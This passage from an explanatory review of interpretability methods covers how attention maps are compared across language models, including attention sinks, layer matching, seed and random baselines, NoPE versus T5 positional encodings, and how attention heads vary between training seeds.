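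A second experiment showed that removing the sink isn't always better. Papamichalis and Ruane removed the 20% of heads that most resembled another head, then measured perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse. For Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity rose from 15 to 2,094 when they chose the heads by ordinary JSD, but only to 71 when they dropped the sink first. For Pythia-1.4B, it rose from 20 to only 33 with ordinary JSD, but to 593 without the sink. They found that the sink helped tell heads apart in language models where its share of attention varied widely between heads. But when a rule based on this variation was tested on three new models, it was right for one, wrong for another, and made no prediction for the third.

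A researcher who drops the sink also has to locate it in each model, because its position varies. According to *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025), Llama-2-7B splits the weight between two sinks, while the sink tends to be the second token in Qwen2.5-7B and is the first in Qwen2.5-14B. Dropping the first column from every map would therefore remove the sink from some models and leave it in others. Attention to the first token can also vary with the input. A small fraction of Qwen2.5-7B's heads gave the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on web text, but almost none did on exam questions.

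It is safer to report the sink share and the distance between the remaining weights separately. The Aitchison distance, which compares ratios between weights, makes this easy because its square is the sum of one part for the sink and one for the other tokens. In the extended worked example, the sink part is zero, so adding the sink leaves the distance at 2.75.

Measures of how broadly a head attends also need to separate the sink from the rest of the row. Researchers often use entropy, which is highest when attention is spread evenly across the row, but a growing sink can lower it even if the head divides the rest of its attention in the same way. Papamichalis and Ruane found that from one layer to the next, the entropy of the whole row and the entropy without the sink changed in opposite directions in 9% to 47% of cases, depending on the model.

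### Which layers should be compared?

Researchers usually compare layer 1 with layer 1, layer 2 with layer 2 and so on, as Kazemnejad and colleagues do. This makes sense for models with the same number of layers, but it assumes that both models perform the same computations at the same depth.

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) compared heads that attend to the previous token across nine training runs at each of four Pythia sizes. These heads appeared at nearly the same point in training, after about 2 billion tokens, but their location was less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter models, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others. Comparing two such runs layer by layer would match a previous-token head with something else and show a difference, even though both runs had the same kind of head one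 layer apart.

Matching each head with any head in the other model avoids this problem. In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, this gives each head 64 candidates instead of 8. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* tried this and found that the similarity between runs rose only slightly. Most heads still had their best match in the same layer or a nearby one, although the matches were more scattered in the middle layers. Same-layer comparison is therefore a reasonable approximation for these models, but it is least reliable in the middle layers.

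Many studies then average the distances over the layers to get one number for a pair of models. A plain average gives more influence to layers with large distances. If layer 2 has a distance of 0.30 bits and layer 9, with a strong sink, has 0.03, then a 10% increase in layer 2 changes the average as much as a doubling in layer 9. The average can also hide a difference confined to one layer. In a twelve-layer model with a distance of 0.60 bits in one layer and 0.02 in each of the others, the average is only 0.07.

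When models have different numbers of layers, their layers can be matched by relative depth, which is the layer's number divided by the total. Layer 5 of 8 has a relative depth of 0.625. In a twelve-layer model, this falls halfway between layers 7 and 8, so the researcher has to round or average the two. The formula also gives first layers different relative depths in different models. The first layer of a two-layer model is at 0.5, the same as the fourth layer of an eight-layer model, even though only a first layer works directly on the input. Using (layer − 1)/(total − 1) instead would put every first layer at 0 and every last layer at 1.

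The evidence for comparing layers by relative depth is mixed. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* mapped heads from models of several depths by how each head's output varied across prompts, and heads at similar relative depths clustered together. Trott, however, found little consistency across Pythia sizes in where previous-token heads formed, though they tended somewhat towards the middle layers.

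### Quarters and a reference distance

Gao and colleagues divided each model's layers into quarters, a coarser version of relative depth, to study how attention changes with model size and instruction tuning. They compared LLaMA with its instruction-tuned versions, Alpaca and Vicuna, on sentences from five English science articles. Each quarter had 8 of the 32 layers in the 7-billion-parameter models and 10 of the 40 layers in the 13-billion-parameter models. They also dropped the marker at the start of each sentence and rescaled the attention rows, because the people whose eye movements they compared with the models hadn't seen the marker. This would also have removed any attention sink at that position.

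Gao and colleagues judged whether a divergence was large by comparing it with the divergence between two versions of Vicuna 13B, v0 and v1.1. The two versions have the same training data and strategy, apart from small differences in message separators and in how training calculates the error. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters changed attention by more than this reference divergence in all three model families, while instruction tuning did so only for Vicuna 13B. They concluded that size considerably changes the general distribution of attention and that instruction tuning has a limited effect.

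They used the same reference to test how much a model's attention to a sentence changes when an instruction such as "Please translate this sentence into German:" comes before it. The change exceeded the reference in all the models, especially in the early layers. In later layers the change declined for LLaMA but rose for Alpaca and Vicuna. In most layers, a prefix of five random words didn't produce this difference between the tuned and untuned models.

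The reference suits the question about instruction tuning better than the one about size. Both versions of Vicuna 13B started from the same trained LLaMA model, as did LLaMA's other tuned versions, but LLaMA 7B and 13B came from separate training runs. Two 7-billion-parameter models trained from different seeds might also differ by more than the two Vicunas do, so comparing the distance between LLaMA 7B and 13B with the reference can't separate the effect of size from the effect of separate training.

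### Seed and random baselines

Distances can be compared against a seed baseline, which is the distance between two runs that differ only in their random seed. If models with different positional encodings are no further apart than two runs of the same model, their attention maps give no evidence that the encoding made a difference. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained a second NoPE model to provide this kind of baseline.

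A single pair of runs shows how far apart two seeds can be, but not how much that distance varies. Five runs of each model give ten pairs within each model and 25 pairs between them, although the pairs aren't independent because each run appears in several. Both models need their own runs, since one may vary more than the other. If two runs of model A are typically 0.02 bits apart and two runs of model B are 0.14 apart, a distance of 0.12 between A and B is large compared with the variation in A but within the variation in B. The average of the two within-model distances, 0.08, is a reasonable baseline, but the separate figures should be reported too.

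The other end of the scale is a random baseline, the distance expected between maps that have nothing in common. The calculation has to include every step of the real comparison, so if a study reports the closest of 144 head pairs, the baseline should also be the closest of 144 pairs.

Gröger and colleagues apply this principle by shuffling the inputs, so that one network's response to a text is paired with the other's response to a different text. They repeat the whole search many times on shuffled data and use the results to choose a threshold that unrelated networks would rarely exceed. They set similarities below the threshold to 0 and rescale the rest so that the maximum stays at 1. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same shuffle for every layer of a network. This preserves the relationships between that network's layers but breaks the link with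 the other network.

The correction changed a well-known finding from earlier studies, that networks represent their inputs more similarly as they grow, even when some process images and others text. Gröger and colleagues found that after the correction, most of this trend disappeared for measures of overall structure, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained.

### A score between the two baselines

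The two baselines can be combined to put a distance on a common scale. The following score is an illustration, not a published standard:

score = (between-model distance − seed baseline) / (random baseline − seed baseline)

A score of 0 means that the two models are as close as two runs of the same model, and a score of 1 means that they are as far apart as unrelated maps. Suppose two layers have these distances in bits:

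| | Between models | Seed baseline | Random baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Layer 2** | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.125 |
| **Layer 9** | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.128 |

The raw distance is twice as large in layer 2, but the scores are almost the same. In both layers, the distance is about an eighth of the way from the seed baseline to the random one.

The score does not measure how certain the difference is, so it should be reported with the spread of the seed distances. In layer 9, the distance between models is six times the seed baseline, while in layer 2 it is only one and a half times. If distances between pairs of seeds in layer 2 range from 0.04 to 0.13 bits, a distance of 0.12 between models could easily be chance. If those in layer 9 range from 0.008 to 0.012, a distance of 0.06 is clearly outside the usual variation.

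It also depends on using a suitable random baseline for each layer. Suppose every head in layer 9 gives 0.8 of its attention to a sink. Random rows with the same sink would be only a fifth as far apart, at 0.08 bits instead of 0.40. The score for layer 9 would then be 0.05/0.07, or 0.71, which suggests the models have little in common there beyond the sink.

### Choosing the random baseline

Even without a sink, the score for layer 2 can change greatly with the choice of random baseline. In this table, 0.28 is the expected JSD between two random rows over many tokens, and the other distances are invented:

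| Random baseline | Distance (bits) | Score for layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Random rows, mostly sharp** | 0.40 | 0.125 |
| **Random rows, all equally likely** | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| **Shuffled inputs** | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| **Untrained models** | 0.05 | −1.33 |

Random rows are easy to generate, and Wen and colleagues use them for their bracket experiments. But the distance between random rows depends on how sharp they are and whether they obey the causal mask. For a ten-token text with all rows equally likely, the expected squared distance is 1.64 without the mask and 2.22 with it, because the early rows spread their weight over fewer tokens. This distance is also not the maximum. A head that attends to the previous token and one that attends to the first token are one bit apart on most rows, so two trained models can score above 1.

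Untrained models have the right architecture and mask, but their attention is often nearly even because their attention scores start out small. If the scores in the earlier example, 0, 3, 1 and 0, were ten times smaller, the row for "it" would be 0.22, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.22. Two untrained models can therefore be closer together than two trained ones. In the table, the distance between the untrained models is below the seed baseline, which makes the score negative and meaningless. Comparing a trained model with an untrained one would give a larger distance, but much of it would reflect the difference between sharp and even attention.

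A shuffled-input baseline compares the trained models' attention maps for different texts of the same length. Patterns that don't depend on the words, such as sinks and attention to the previous token, survive the shuffle and make the baseline distance small. The score then measures how similarly the models' attention responds to the content of a particular text. In a study of positional encodings, this can remove the effect being studied, since two models that handle position in the same way will still look similar after the shuffle. Random rows with a matching sink and mask suit such a study better because they leave the positional patterns in the comparison.

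## Does a model without positional encoding attend like one with relative encoding?

In the study that introduced this test, NoPE models attended most like models with T5's relative bias ("T5 models") and least like models with absolute embeddings or Rotary. Kazemnejad and colleagues took this as a sign that a model without positional encoding learns relative encoding. The attention distances support a weaker conclusion, and later work on how NoPE models track position supports only part of it.

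### Ten tasks and five encodings

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained a separate model from random weights for every combination of task and encoding, using three seeds. Every model had 12 layers with 12 heads each and about 107 million weights. The ten tasks included copying a list of words, adding long numbers, sorting, and deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s. Two of the tasks came from established datasets. One was SCAN, in which the model translates a command such as "jump twice and run left" into the actions that carry it out.

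On problems longer than those in training, NoPE had the best average rank, with T5's relative bias close behind. ALiBi ranked in the middle, and absolute embeddings and Rotary did worst. Although Rotary's formula depends on relative distance, its models generalized more like those with absolute embeddings than like those with other relative encodings.

The advantage of NoPE was less clear at a larger scale. Kazemnejad and colleagues also trained three models with 1.3 billion weights on computer code, using texts of up to 1,024 tokens. The table shows their perplexity on files of 2,250 to 2,500 tokens, depending on how much of the file they could see:

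| Visible tokens | NoPE | ALiBi | Rotary |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1,024** | 2.45 | 2.50 | 2.42 |
| **1,400** | 2.16 | 2.36 | 155 |
| **2,048** | 146 | 44 | 750 |

NoPE was slightly better than ALiBi at 1,400 tokens but much worse at 2,048. In a preliminary test, the three models performed identically after fine-tuning on the original tasks, whose problems were far shorter than 1,024 tokens. There was no T5 model of this size.

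### The comparison on SCAN

Kazemnejad and colleagues used the models trained on SCAN to test their hypothesis that similar algorithms produce similar attention. They compared NoPE with each of the other four encodings, and with a second NoPE run as the seed baseline. Both models in a pair received the same command followed by its correct answer, so a model's own mistakes couldn't affect its attention maps. In each layer, they kept the smallest of the 144 JSDs between heads.

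Of the four encodings, T5's relative bias was closest to NoPE, while absolute embeddings and Rotary were furthest away. This trend held in every layer and every range of lengths, including lengths the models had seen in training, so the breakdown of Rotary and absolute embeddings on unfamiliar lengths doesn't fully explain it.

Kazemnejad and colleagues interpret these results cautiously at first. They conclude more firmly that NoPE can learn both absolute and relative positions but "uses the latter in practice".

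The comparison has a seed baseline for NoPE but none for T5, so it doesn't show how much the distance would vary between T5 runs. It also doesn't include distances between the other encodings. The T5 model might be the closest match for the ALiBi and Rotary models too, and then we would learn little about NoPE in particular from its closeness to T5.

This could happen because the minimum distance tends to be lower for layers with varied heads, which are more likely to include one that resembles any given head. Kazemnejad and colleagues found such variety in a released T5 model with 3 billion weights. They plotted its learned biases and saw that some heads masked distant tokens while others attended to them.

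### Short-range and long-range attention

In a separate experiment, Kazemnejad and colleagues examined how far back the models attend after being trained to add numbers with a scratchpad, writing out the intermediate steps before the answer. Each step adds one pair of digits, records the carry and copies out the digits that remain. A model can therefore find the next digits either in the original problem or in the latest step.

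For each output token, Kazemnejad and colleagues measured the distance to the tokens it attended to, as a fraction of the text so far, and combined the results from all heads and layers in a histogram. NoPE and T5 had two peaks, one for nearby tokens and one for distant tokens. ALiBi strongly favoured nearby tokens, while Rotary and absolute embeddings spread their attention more evenly over all distances. NoPE and T5 also performed best on this task, which led Kazemnejad and colleagues to suggest that the two-peaked pattern works better.

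Unlike the minimum distance, the histogram doesn't depend on a single pair of heads. But it combines all 144 heads of a model, so it doesn't show which head attends where, or to which words. An even histogram can also hide heads with precise positional patterns. For example, *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) shows that Gemma 7B, a Rotary model, has a head that attends to the previous token and others that attend to the current token.

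Other encodings can also produce two peaks. *HoPE* (2024) found that models with learned absolute embeddings and models with rotary embeddings both show a U-shaped pattern, with more attention to nearby tokens and to the first few tokens. The distant peak in the addition experiment could partly be an attention sink, since the first token is as far back as a head can attend. The contrast between encodings may therefore depend on the task and on how the models were trained.

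### How a NoPE model could compute position

Kazemnejad and colleagues prove two theorems about what a NoPE model can represent. The first is that a single layer can recover each token's absolute position. Their proof constructs a head that does this, assuming every text begins with a start marker.

The head gives every token the same key, so it spreads its attention evenly. Because of the causal mask, the token at position t can see t tokens and gives each a weight of 1/t. The start marker has a value of 1 and all other tokens have a value of 0, so the head's output is

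output(t) = (1/t) × 1 + (1/t) × 0 + ... = 1/t

The token at position t receives 1/t, so the fifth token receives 0.2 and the tenth receives 0.1. If the layer's feed-forward block is large enough, it can then approximately convert 1/t into t. Without the causal mask, every token would attend to the whole text and receive the same output.

This signal would be harder to use in long texts, because the output falls by 0.05 between the fourth and fifth tokens but by only a millionth between the 1,000th and 1,001st.

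The second theorem states that later layers can turn these absolute positions into a relative encoding. The query of the token at position t contains the numbers (1, −t), and the key of the token at position i contains (i, 1). Their dot product adds the following term to the score that depends on content:

1 × i + (−t) × 1 = −(t − i)

When the fifth token attends to the third, for example, the term is −2. The score falls by 1 for each token of distance, so this construction is equivalent to ALiBi with a rate of 1.

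A head that penalizes distance can have the same attention map as one that favours high position numbers, so the map can't show whether a head uses this relative term or an absolute one. The two terms differ only by −t, which is the same throughout a row, and adding the same number to every score in a row leaves the softmax unchanged. For the third token, the distance terms −2, −1 and 0 give weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and so do the absolute positions 1, 2 and 3.

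T5's relative bias can be more complicated than a steady penalty. A T5 head can, for instance, favour tokens exactly three places back over both nearer and more distant ones. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that a NoPE model's feed-forward block can write other functions of position, which would allow more complex relative encodings. One possibility is to use waves:

cos(ωt) cos(ωi) + sin(ωt) sin(ωi) = cos(ω(t − i))

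The result depends only on the distance between the tokens. By adding waves with different values of ω, a model could approximate any pattern over a limited range of distances. But it would have to learn to compute the waves and store them in its hidden vectors, while a T5 model only has to learn one number for each distance bin. The theorems prove that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them.

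### Did NoPE become like T5, or T5 like NoPE?

The first layer of a NoPE model can't use relative position, because its queries and keys depend only on the words. If a command contains "jump" twice, a later token must give both occurrences the same weight in each first-layer head. Yet Kazemnejad and colleagues found the same resemblance to T5 in this layer, so something other than a learned relative encoding must explain it there.

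One explanation is that T5 models can easily behave like NoPE models. If a T5 head learns the same bias for every distance, the bias has no effect on the softmax, and the head works like a NoPE head. ALiBi's penalties are fixed, but some are small. In a layer of eight heads, the smallest lowers a score by only 0.2 over 50 tokens. To work like a NoPE head, a head with absolute embeddings or Rotary has to learn queries and keys that suppress the positional signal.

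Kazemnejad and colleagues found that T5 was closest to NoPE, followed by ALiBi and then the other two. This order could arise if the closest pair of heads in each layer mostly responds to content. Researchers could check this by looking at the learned biases of the T5 heads in those pairs. If the biases hardly change with distance, the T5 heads are behaving like NoPE heads.

Gu and colleagues found an example of this in six-layer models trained with several encodings. In one task, the models counted how many times any of 20 chosen words appeared in a random sequence, so position didn't matter. The model without positional encoding (NoPE) and the one with T5's relative encoding both did well, and the T5 model's position bias shrank towards zero during training.

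In the other task, the models had to determine the distance between two marked words. Rotary was 93% accurate and absolute embeddings came second. NoPE and T5 both failed, with NoPE at 3.5%. This supports the grouping in the SCAN results, since NoPE and T5 succeeded and failed on the same tasks. But it isn't evidence that they represent position in the same way, because the counting task didn't require position and neither model learned the distance task.

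The distance task also shows how the minimum distance between heads could miss the most important head. When Gu and colleagues removed one particular head from the first layer of the Rotary model, its accuracy fell by about 60%, while removing any other head had almost no effect. If that head's attention is unlike anything in the NoPE model, the minimum will come from another pair of heads and won't reflect the head that handles position.

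Kazemnejad and colleagues measured attention distances only on SCAN, and they didn't alter any heads to test what the closest pairs of heads contributed to the answers. Even if the attention maps had matched perfectly, the two models would still have different mechanisms, because a T5 model adds a learned bias directly to each attention score, while a NoPE model has to compute position, store it in its hidden vectors and use it through its queries and keys.

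### Position in the hidden vectors

Several studies have looked for this stored information. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict each token's position from its hidden vector. In a NoPE model, the probe did no better than chance in the first layer. Within four layers, the vectors appeared to contain more information about position than those of an ALiBi model. By the middle layer, the probe was about as accurate as in a model with learned absolute embeddings.

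On this measure, NoPE resembles absolute encoding, although absolute encoding was among the methods least similar to NoPE in the attention comparison. The two results are compatible, because a NoPE model could store absolute positions and use them to calculate distances, as in the second theorem. But the probe shows only that the vectors contain positional information, not that the model uses it.

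A model without positional encoding may get position information from the variance of its hidden vectors. An average of t independent values has 1/t the variance of a single value, so averaging over more tokens tends to make later vectors smaller. *LEDiT* (2025), a study of image generation without positional encoding, proves under certain assumptions that the variance of a causal attention layer's output reveals position.

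Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, propose another source: nearby tokens have similar vectors. The fourth and fifth tokens average over almost the same set of tokens, while the fourth and twentieth share much less. Zuo and colleagues trained six-layer NoPE models with 10.6 million weights on four tasks that require position, including addition and reversing a string of digits. For each token, they compared pairs of earlier tokens and recorded how often the nearer one had the more similar vector. By chance, this would happen about half the time. For the reversal task, the results were:

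| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| **Input** | 49% | 58% |
| **Layer 1** | 97% | 91% |
| **Layer 3** | 99% | 99% |
| **Layer 4** | 99% | 88% |
| **Layer 6** | 99% | 83% |

The pattern appears after one layer, even in an untrained model, so the causal mask can produce it without learning. Training weakens it in the later layers but doesn't remove it. Zuo and colleagues also tested the variance explanation. In untrained models, the vectors tended to get steadily smaller with position. After training, this order was much less reliable, and in one example of the reversal task, the vectors in the last layer got larger with position instead. They concluded that variance alone may not be enough to represent position accurately.

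Simple averaging produces a similarity between outputs that depends on the ratio of their positions, while T5's bias depends on the difference. If attention is even and the tokens' value vectors are unrelated and equally long, the cosine similarity between the outputs at positions i and t is √(i/t), which is 0.89 both for positions 4 and 5 and for positions 400 and 500. A NoPE model would need further processing to turn this similarity into a distance like T5's.

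T5 models may not need to store position in this way. Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) explain in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* that relative encodings supply position during the attention calculation and leave no lasting trace of it in the hidden vectors. In their experiments, models with Rotary or a learned relative bias only weakly represented where tokens were in a document's structure. However, these models read text in both directions, so they had no causal mask.

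A decoder-only T5 model has the same causal mask as a NoPE model, so it could store similar positional information in addition to using its bias. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) provides related evidence from Rotary models, separating their absolute-position signal into a part from the causal mask and a part from the residual stream. It measures the second part by letting tokens attend in both directions, which removes the mask's contribution. All decoder-only models may therefore share some of NoPE's mechanism. But this can't explain why NoPE's attention is closer to T5's than to Rotary's, because all three have the same mask.

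### Is the causal mask acting as an encoding?

The observation that decoder-only models can work without positional encoding is older than the studies above. *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (2025) gives an explanation that it describes as well known among researchers before large language models. Researchers still disagree about what kind of positional information the causal mask provides.

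Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, argue that the mask gives early tokens more influence but doesn't imitate a positional encoding. If each token attends evenly to itself and every earlier token, the fourth token draws 25% of its information from the first token in the first layer. This share rises to 52% in the second layer, because the tokens it draws from already contain information from the first, and to 72% in the third. Wu and colleagues prove that the share approaches 100% as layers are added, for a simplified network with limits on the size of its weights. According to *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), theoretical work by Herasimchyk and colleagues in 2026 also finds a bias towards early positions in deeper layers.

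Wu and colleagues tested their explanation against Kazemnejad and colleagues' hypothesis that the mask can simulate a positional encoding. They trained small networks on sequences of eight items, each followed by a label. The network then saw another item and had to give the label of the matching item in the sequence. In the training data, the match was the first or the last item, with equal probability.

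Two-layer networks with sinusoidal absolute embeddings or Rotary learned to favour both ends of the sequence, while a network with a causal mask and no positional encoding (NoPE) learned to favour only the beginning. Wu and colleagues argue that if the mask were simulating a positional encoding, the NoPE network should have been able to learn to favour the end as well.

This is evidence that NoPE models don't always learn a flexible positional encoding, but it doesn't contradict the two theorems. The networks had one head per layer and no feed-forward block between the attention layers, and their sequences had no start marker. The first theorem's construction relies on a feed-forward block and a start marker. The full-sized models that Kazemnejad and colleagues trained might therefore have learned something that these networks couldn't. The experiment also didn't include a T5 model, so it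 doesn't show whether T5 would have behaved differently.

### Longer texts and mixed models

NoPE and Rotary also respond differently to texts longer than those in training. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) compared two models with 1.1 billion weights, trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. The NoPE model could handle texts about 20% longer than those in training without a large increase in perplexity, compared with about 10% for Rotary. In both models, perplexity began to rise at about the same text length as the entropy of attention, which measures how widely the heads spread their attention across tokens.

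Wang and colleagues then multiplied all the attention scores by a constant. A factor of 1.2, which makes the softmax concentrate more on the highest scores, reduced the NoPE model's perplexity on 4,096-token passages from books from 327 to 16. No factor they tried on the Rotary model, from 0.8 to 1.4, let it handle longer texts. This is probably because longer texts mainly dilute NoPE's attention, but also expose Rotary to rotations it hasn't seen in training. Some NoPE heads remained focused while others spread their attention broadly. Learning a separate factor for each of the 704 heads let the model handle longer texts than a single factor did.

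In *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, Liu, He and Qiu (2026) trained models with 376 million and 776 million parameters in which half the heads in each layer used Rotary and half used no positional encoding (NoPE), so the two kinds of head can be compared within a layer. When the models had to find a piece of information in a 4,000-token text, the NoPE heads were more likely to give the relevant position one of their 64 highest attention weights. They also spread their attention more broadly than the Rotary heads, which more often focused on nearby tokens and the attention sink.

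When Liu and colleagues added random noise to one kind of head at a time, disrupting the Rotary heads reduced performance more than disrupting the NoPE heads. In most cases, the best mix was three Rotary heads for every NoPE head. They suggest that NoPE heads locate information roughly, while Rotary heads help reduce the noise that comes with the NoPE heads' broad attention.

Gu and colleagues also found that combining NoPE and Rotary can help. They tested an attention design from DeepSeek in which each head adds a NoPE score to a Rotary score. On their counting task, it was 97% accurate, compared with 69% for Rotary alone and 78% for NoPE alone. On their distance task, it was 88% accurate, compared with 93% for Rotary alone and 3.5% for NoPE alone.

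These studies support the finding that NoPE differs from Rotary, although a NoPE head in a mixed model can use positional information that the Rotary heads supply. They provide much less support for the finding that NoPE resembles T5. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues trained a T5 model, and Gu and colleagues compared NoPE and T5 by performance, not attention maps. The evidence that NoPE and T5 attend alike still comes mainly from the SCAN and addition experiments.

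## How much do attention heads differ between random seeds?

The SCAN comparison had only one pair of NoPE runs as its seed baseline. Other researchers have trained the same language models many times and found that attention heads can change considerably with the seed, most of all in the middle layers. Few published claims about heads have been checked across seeds. *Position* (2026) observes that researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 small typically don't know whether it exists in a run with a different seed.

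### A stability score from 1,210 models

In the largest of these studies, *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues trained 1,210 decoder-only models in 26 configurations. Twenty-four of the configurations cover every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, feed-forward blocks or none, and weight decay (a training setting that keeps weights small) or none. They trained each of these 50 times on 2 billion tokens. The other two configurations are GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, with and without weight decay, each trained five times on 9 billion tokens. The largest models have 124 million weights. All the models use learned absolute position embeddings, so the results may not carry over to NoPE or T5 models.

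Bali and colleagues pick one run as the anchor and score each of its heads in four steps. They compute its cosine similarity to every head in the same layer of another run, average over 100 prompts, keep the best match, and then average the best matches over all the other runs. The stability of head h over N runs is therefore

S(h) = (1/(N − 1)) Σₙ max_g s(h, g)

where n goes through the other runs, g through the heads in the same layer of run n, and s is the similarity of two heads averaged over the prompts. Suppose a layer has three heads and there are three runs. If the anchor head scores 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5 against the heads of the second run and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5 against those of the third, its best matches score 0.9 and 0.6, and its stability is 0.75. A layer's stability is the average over its heads.

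The prompts were 15 to 80 tokens long. ChatGPT wrote them, and they included stories, dialogue, lists and the beginnings of computer programs.

### The dip in the middle layers

In a model with 8 layers of 8 heads, stability was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again towards the last layer. The other deep configurations had a similar dip. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was at a relative depth of about 0.4 to 0.8.

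The gap between the most and least stable layers widened as models got deeper. Some widening would occur even if depth had no effect, because the range of a set of scores tends to grow with the number of scores. If layer scores varied at random with the same spread in every model, the expected gap would be about 2.5 times as large with eight layers as with two. GPT-2 small was also trained on different data from the shallower models, so comparing it with them doesn't isolate the effect of depth. The position of the dip is better evidence than the size of the gap, because random variation wouldn't keep putting the lowest score near the middle.

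The gap was also somewhat larger with 8 heads per layer than with 16. This may be partly because each head has twice as many possible matches when there are 16.

A layer can score 0.70 because five of its eight heads have perfect matches and the other three score 0.2, or because every head has only a partial match. As an example of a partial match, suppose two heads both give 0.6 of their attention to the first token and the other 0.4 to a single token, but a different one in each head. The cosine similarity of their rows is 0.36/0.52, or 0.69, although the heads agree only on the first token. Bali and colleagues found both mixed and uniform layers when they plotted the heads separately, so the layer average alone isn't enough to tell which case applies.

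Shared attention of this generic kind is common in trained models. *Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations* (2026) compared attention maps with a set of template shapes, including the "arrowhead", the shape an attention sink produces. The arrowhead best described 69% of head-prompt combinations in GPT-2, 67% in a Qwen2.5 model and 80% in a third model. In all three, it was the most common shape in most layers after the first tenth of the network.

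If the same holds for the models that Bali and colleagues trained, sinks raised the scores of the middle and later layers. Sinks therefore can't explain the dip, and may have made it look shallower than it is. The high scores in the last layers are more doubtful, because strong sinks could produce them even if the rest of the attention didn't match. It is unclear how much this matters, since sinks were weak in the smallest Pythia models and most of the models that Bali and colleagues trained are small too. Recomputing the scores without the sink and comparing them with the originals would show how much of the similarity comes from sinks.

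### Heads that resemble their neighbours

Bali and colleagues also compared each head with the other heads in the same layer and run. Heads resembled each other least in the middle layers, which were also the least stable across seeds. Heads in the early and late layers were more alike.

The two results may be partly the same result. If all eight heads in a layer attended to the previous token, any of them would match any other almost perfectly, and the layer would score close to 1. A layer with eight distinct heads can reach that score only if the other run has a counterpart for each one. High stability in layer 1 could therefore mean that training produces the same eight heads every time, or only that the layer's heads are similar to one another.

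A researcher could help separate these explanations by finding the closest other head in the same run for each head and using that similarity as a reference. If a head scores 0.95 against its best match in a second run but 0.94 against the closest head in its own run, the match is not specific to that head. If the score within its own run is only 0.40, the second run probably contains a counterpart.

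Stability declined most in the middle layers as prompts got longer. Some of the decline occurs because the first row of every map is identical. If the later rows had an average similarity of 0.65 at every length and all the rows were sharp, the total would still drop from 0.72 for five tokens to 0.66 for fifty. The middle layers may also fall further because they have more room to fall than layers that match almost perfectly.

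### Weight decay makes runs more alike

Bali and colleagues made the heads more similar between runs by replacing Adam, a standard method for adjusting weights during training, with AdamW, a version that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Similarity rose clearly in the 8- and 12-layer models with feed-forward blocks and in all the models without them, but only a little in the shallower models with feed-forward blocks. Prediction error on a standard text collection hardly changed.

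Bali and colleagues tried weight decay because they had found that layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in 25 of the 26 configurations, but eight of the 26 have only two layers, so their correlation can only be 1 or −1. In the other 18, it was always negative but ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. Query weights and stability both change with depth, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. The AdamW experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the training directly.

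It is less clear that weight decay makes the heads do more similar things. Smaller queries and keys give smaller attention scores, which spread attention more evenly. Suppose one head scores four tokens 3, 0, 0, 0 and another scores them 0, 3, 0, 0. The cosine similarity of their attention rows is 0.10. If all the scores are halved, it rises to 0.47, although the heads still attend most to different tokens. Bali and colleagues confirmed that AdamW reduced the size of the heads' outputs, but this doesn't show whether attention became broader. A measure based on the ratios between attention weights, such as the Aitchison distance, has a similar problem, since halving the scores halves the distance. It would be more informative to check whether matched heads rank the tokens in the same order, because halving the scores doesn't change the order.

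Another possibility is that weight decay erases traces of the random starting weights. At the settings used for the smaller models, each step shrinks a weight by one part in 100,000, and training on 2 billion tokens takes roughly 390,000 steps. A weight that received no other updates would end at about 2% of its starting value, whereas without decay it would keep that value.

The comparison best isolates the effect of weight decay in the 2-, 4- and 8-layer models, where both sets of runs used the same learning rate (the size of each training adjustment). For GPT-2 small, the learning rate was twice as high with AdamW as with Adam, so the difference in stability may not come from weight decay alone.

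Researchers comparing positional encodings therefore can't use a seed baseline from one training setup for another, since baselines can differ considerably even between models that predict equally well. If they train NoPE without weight decay and T5 with it, the two baselines may differ because of weight decay rather than positional encoding.

### Is the residual stream more stable than the heads?

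If heads vary with the seed while the residual stream stays the same, the runs may be computing the same intermediate quantities but dividing the work differently among heads. By the definitions used here, that would be a shared algorithm with different implementations. Bali and colleagues report something like this: in every layer, the stream just after the heads had added their outputs was more stable than the heads themselves. They suggest this helps explain why separate runs give similar outputs despite different attention.

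The two stability figures come from different measures, however. For the residual stream, Bali and colleagues used CKA, in a form that works with any measure of similarity between vectors. For each run, the researcher builds a table showing how similar the model's vectors are for every pair of inputs. After centering both tables, so that the average of each row and column is zero, CKA is the cosine similarity between them:

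CKA(K, L) = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

K and L are the two centered tables. If similarity means the dot product, this gives the same result as the CKA formula above. Bali and colleagues instead used a similarity that falls along a bell-shaped curve as the distance between two vectors grows.

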